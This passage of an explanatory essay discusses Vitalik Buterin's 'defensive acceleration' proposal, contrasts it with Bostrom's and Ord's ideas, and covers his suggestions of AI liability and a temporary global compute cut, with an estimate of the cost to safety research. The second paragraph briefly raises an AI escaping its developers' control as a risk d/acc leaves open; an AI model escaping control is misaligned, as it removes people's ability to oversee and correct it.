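Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to help defenders without letting one company choose who they are. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include better vaccines and air filters, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. This is close to Bostrom's proposal, but Buterin puts much more weight on keeping power spread out. Bostrom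 counted surveillance as a protective technology, whereas Buterin prefers defences that don't require trusting a government or a company.

Like Ord's version of Bostrom's proposal, defensive acceleration doesn't require anybody to stop. But it doesn't directly address an AI that escapes its developers' control, and defenses such as good air filters would help little if one did. Buterin seems to accept this. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, preparing the means to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

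Such a cut would also take chips away from safety researchers. Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute, so some progress would continue. But on his figures, researchers would learn less than a fifth as much in a month without any compute for safety research as in a month with every chip devoted to it.
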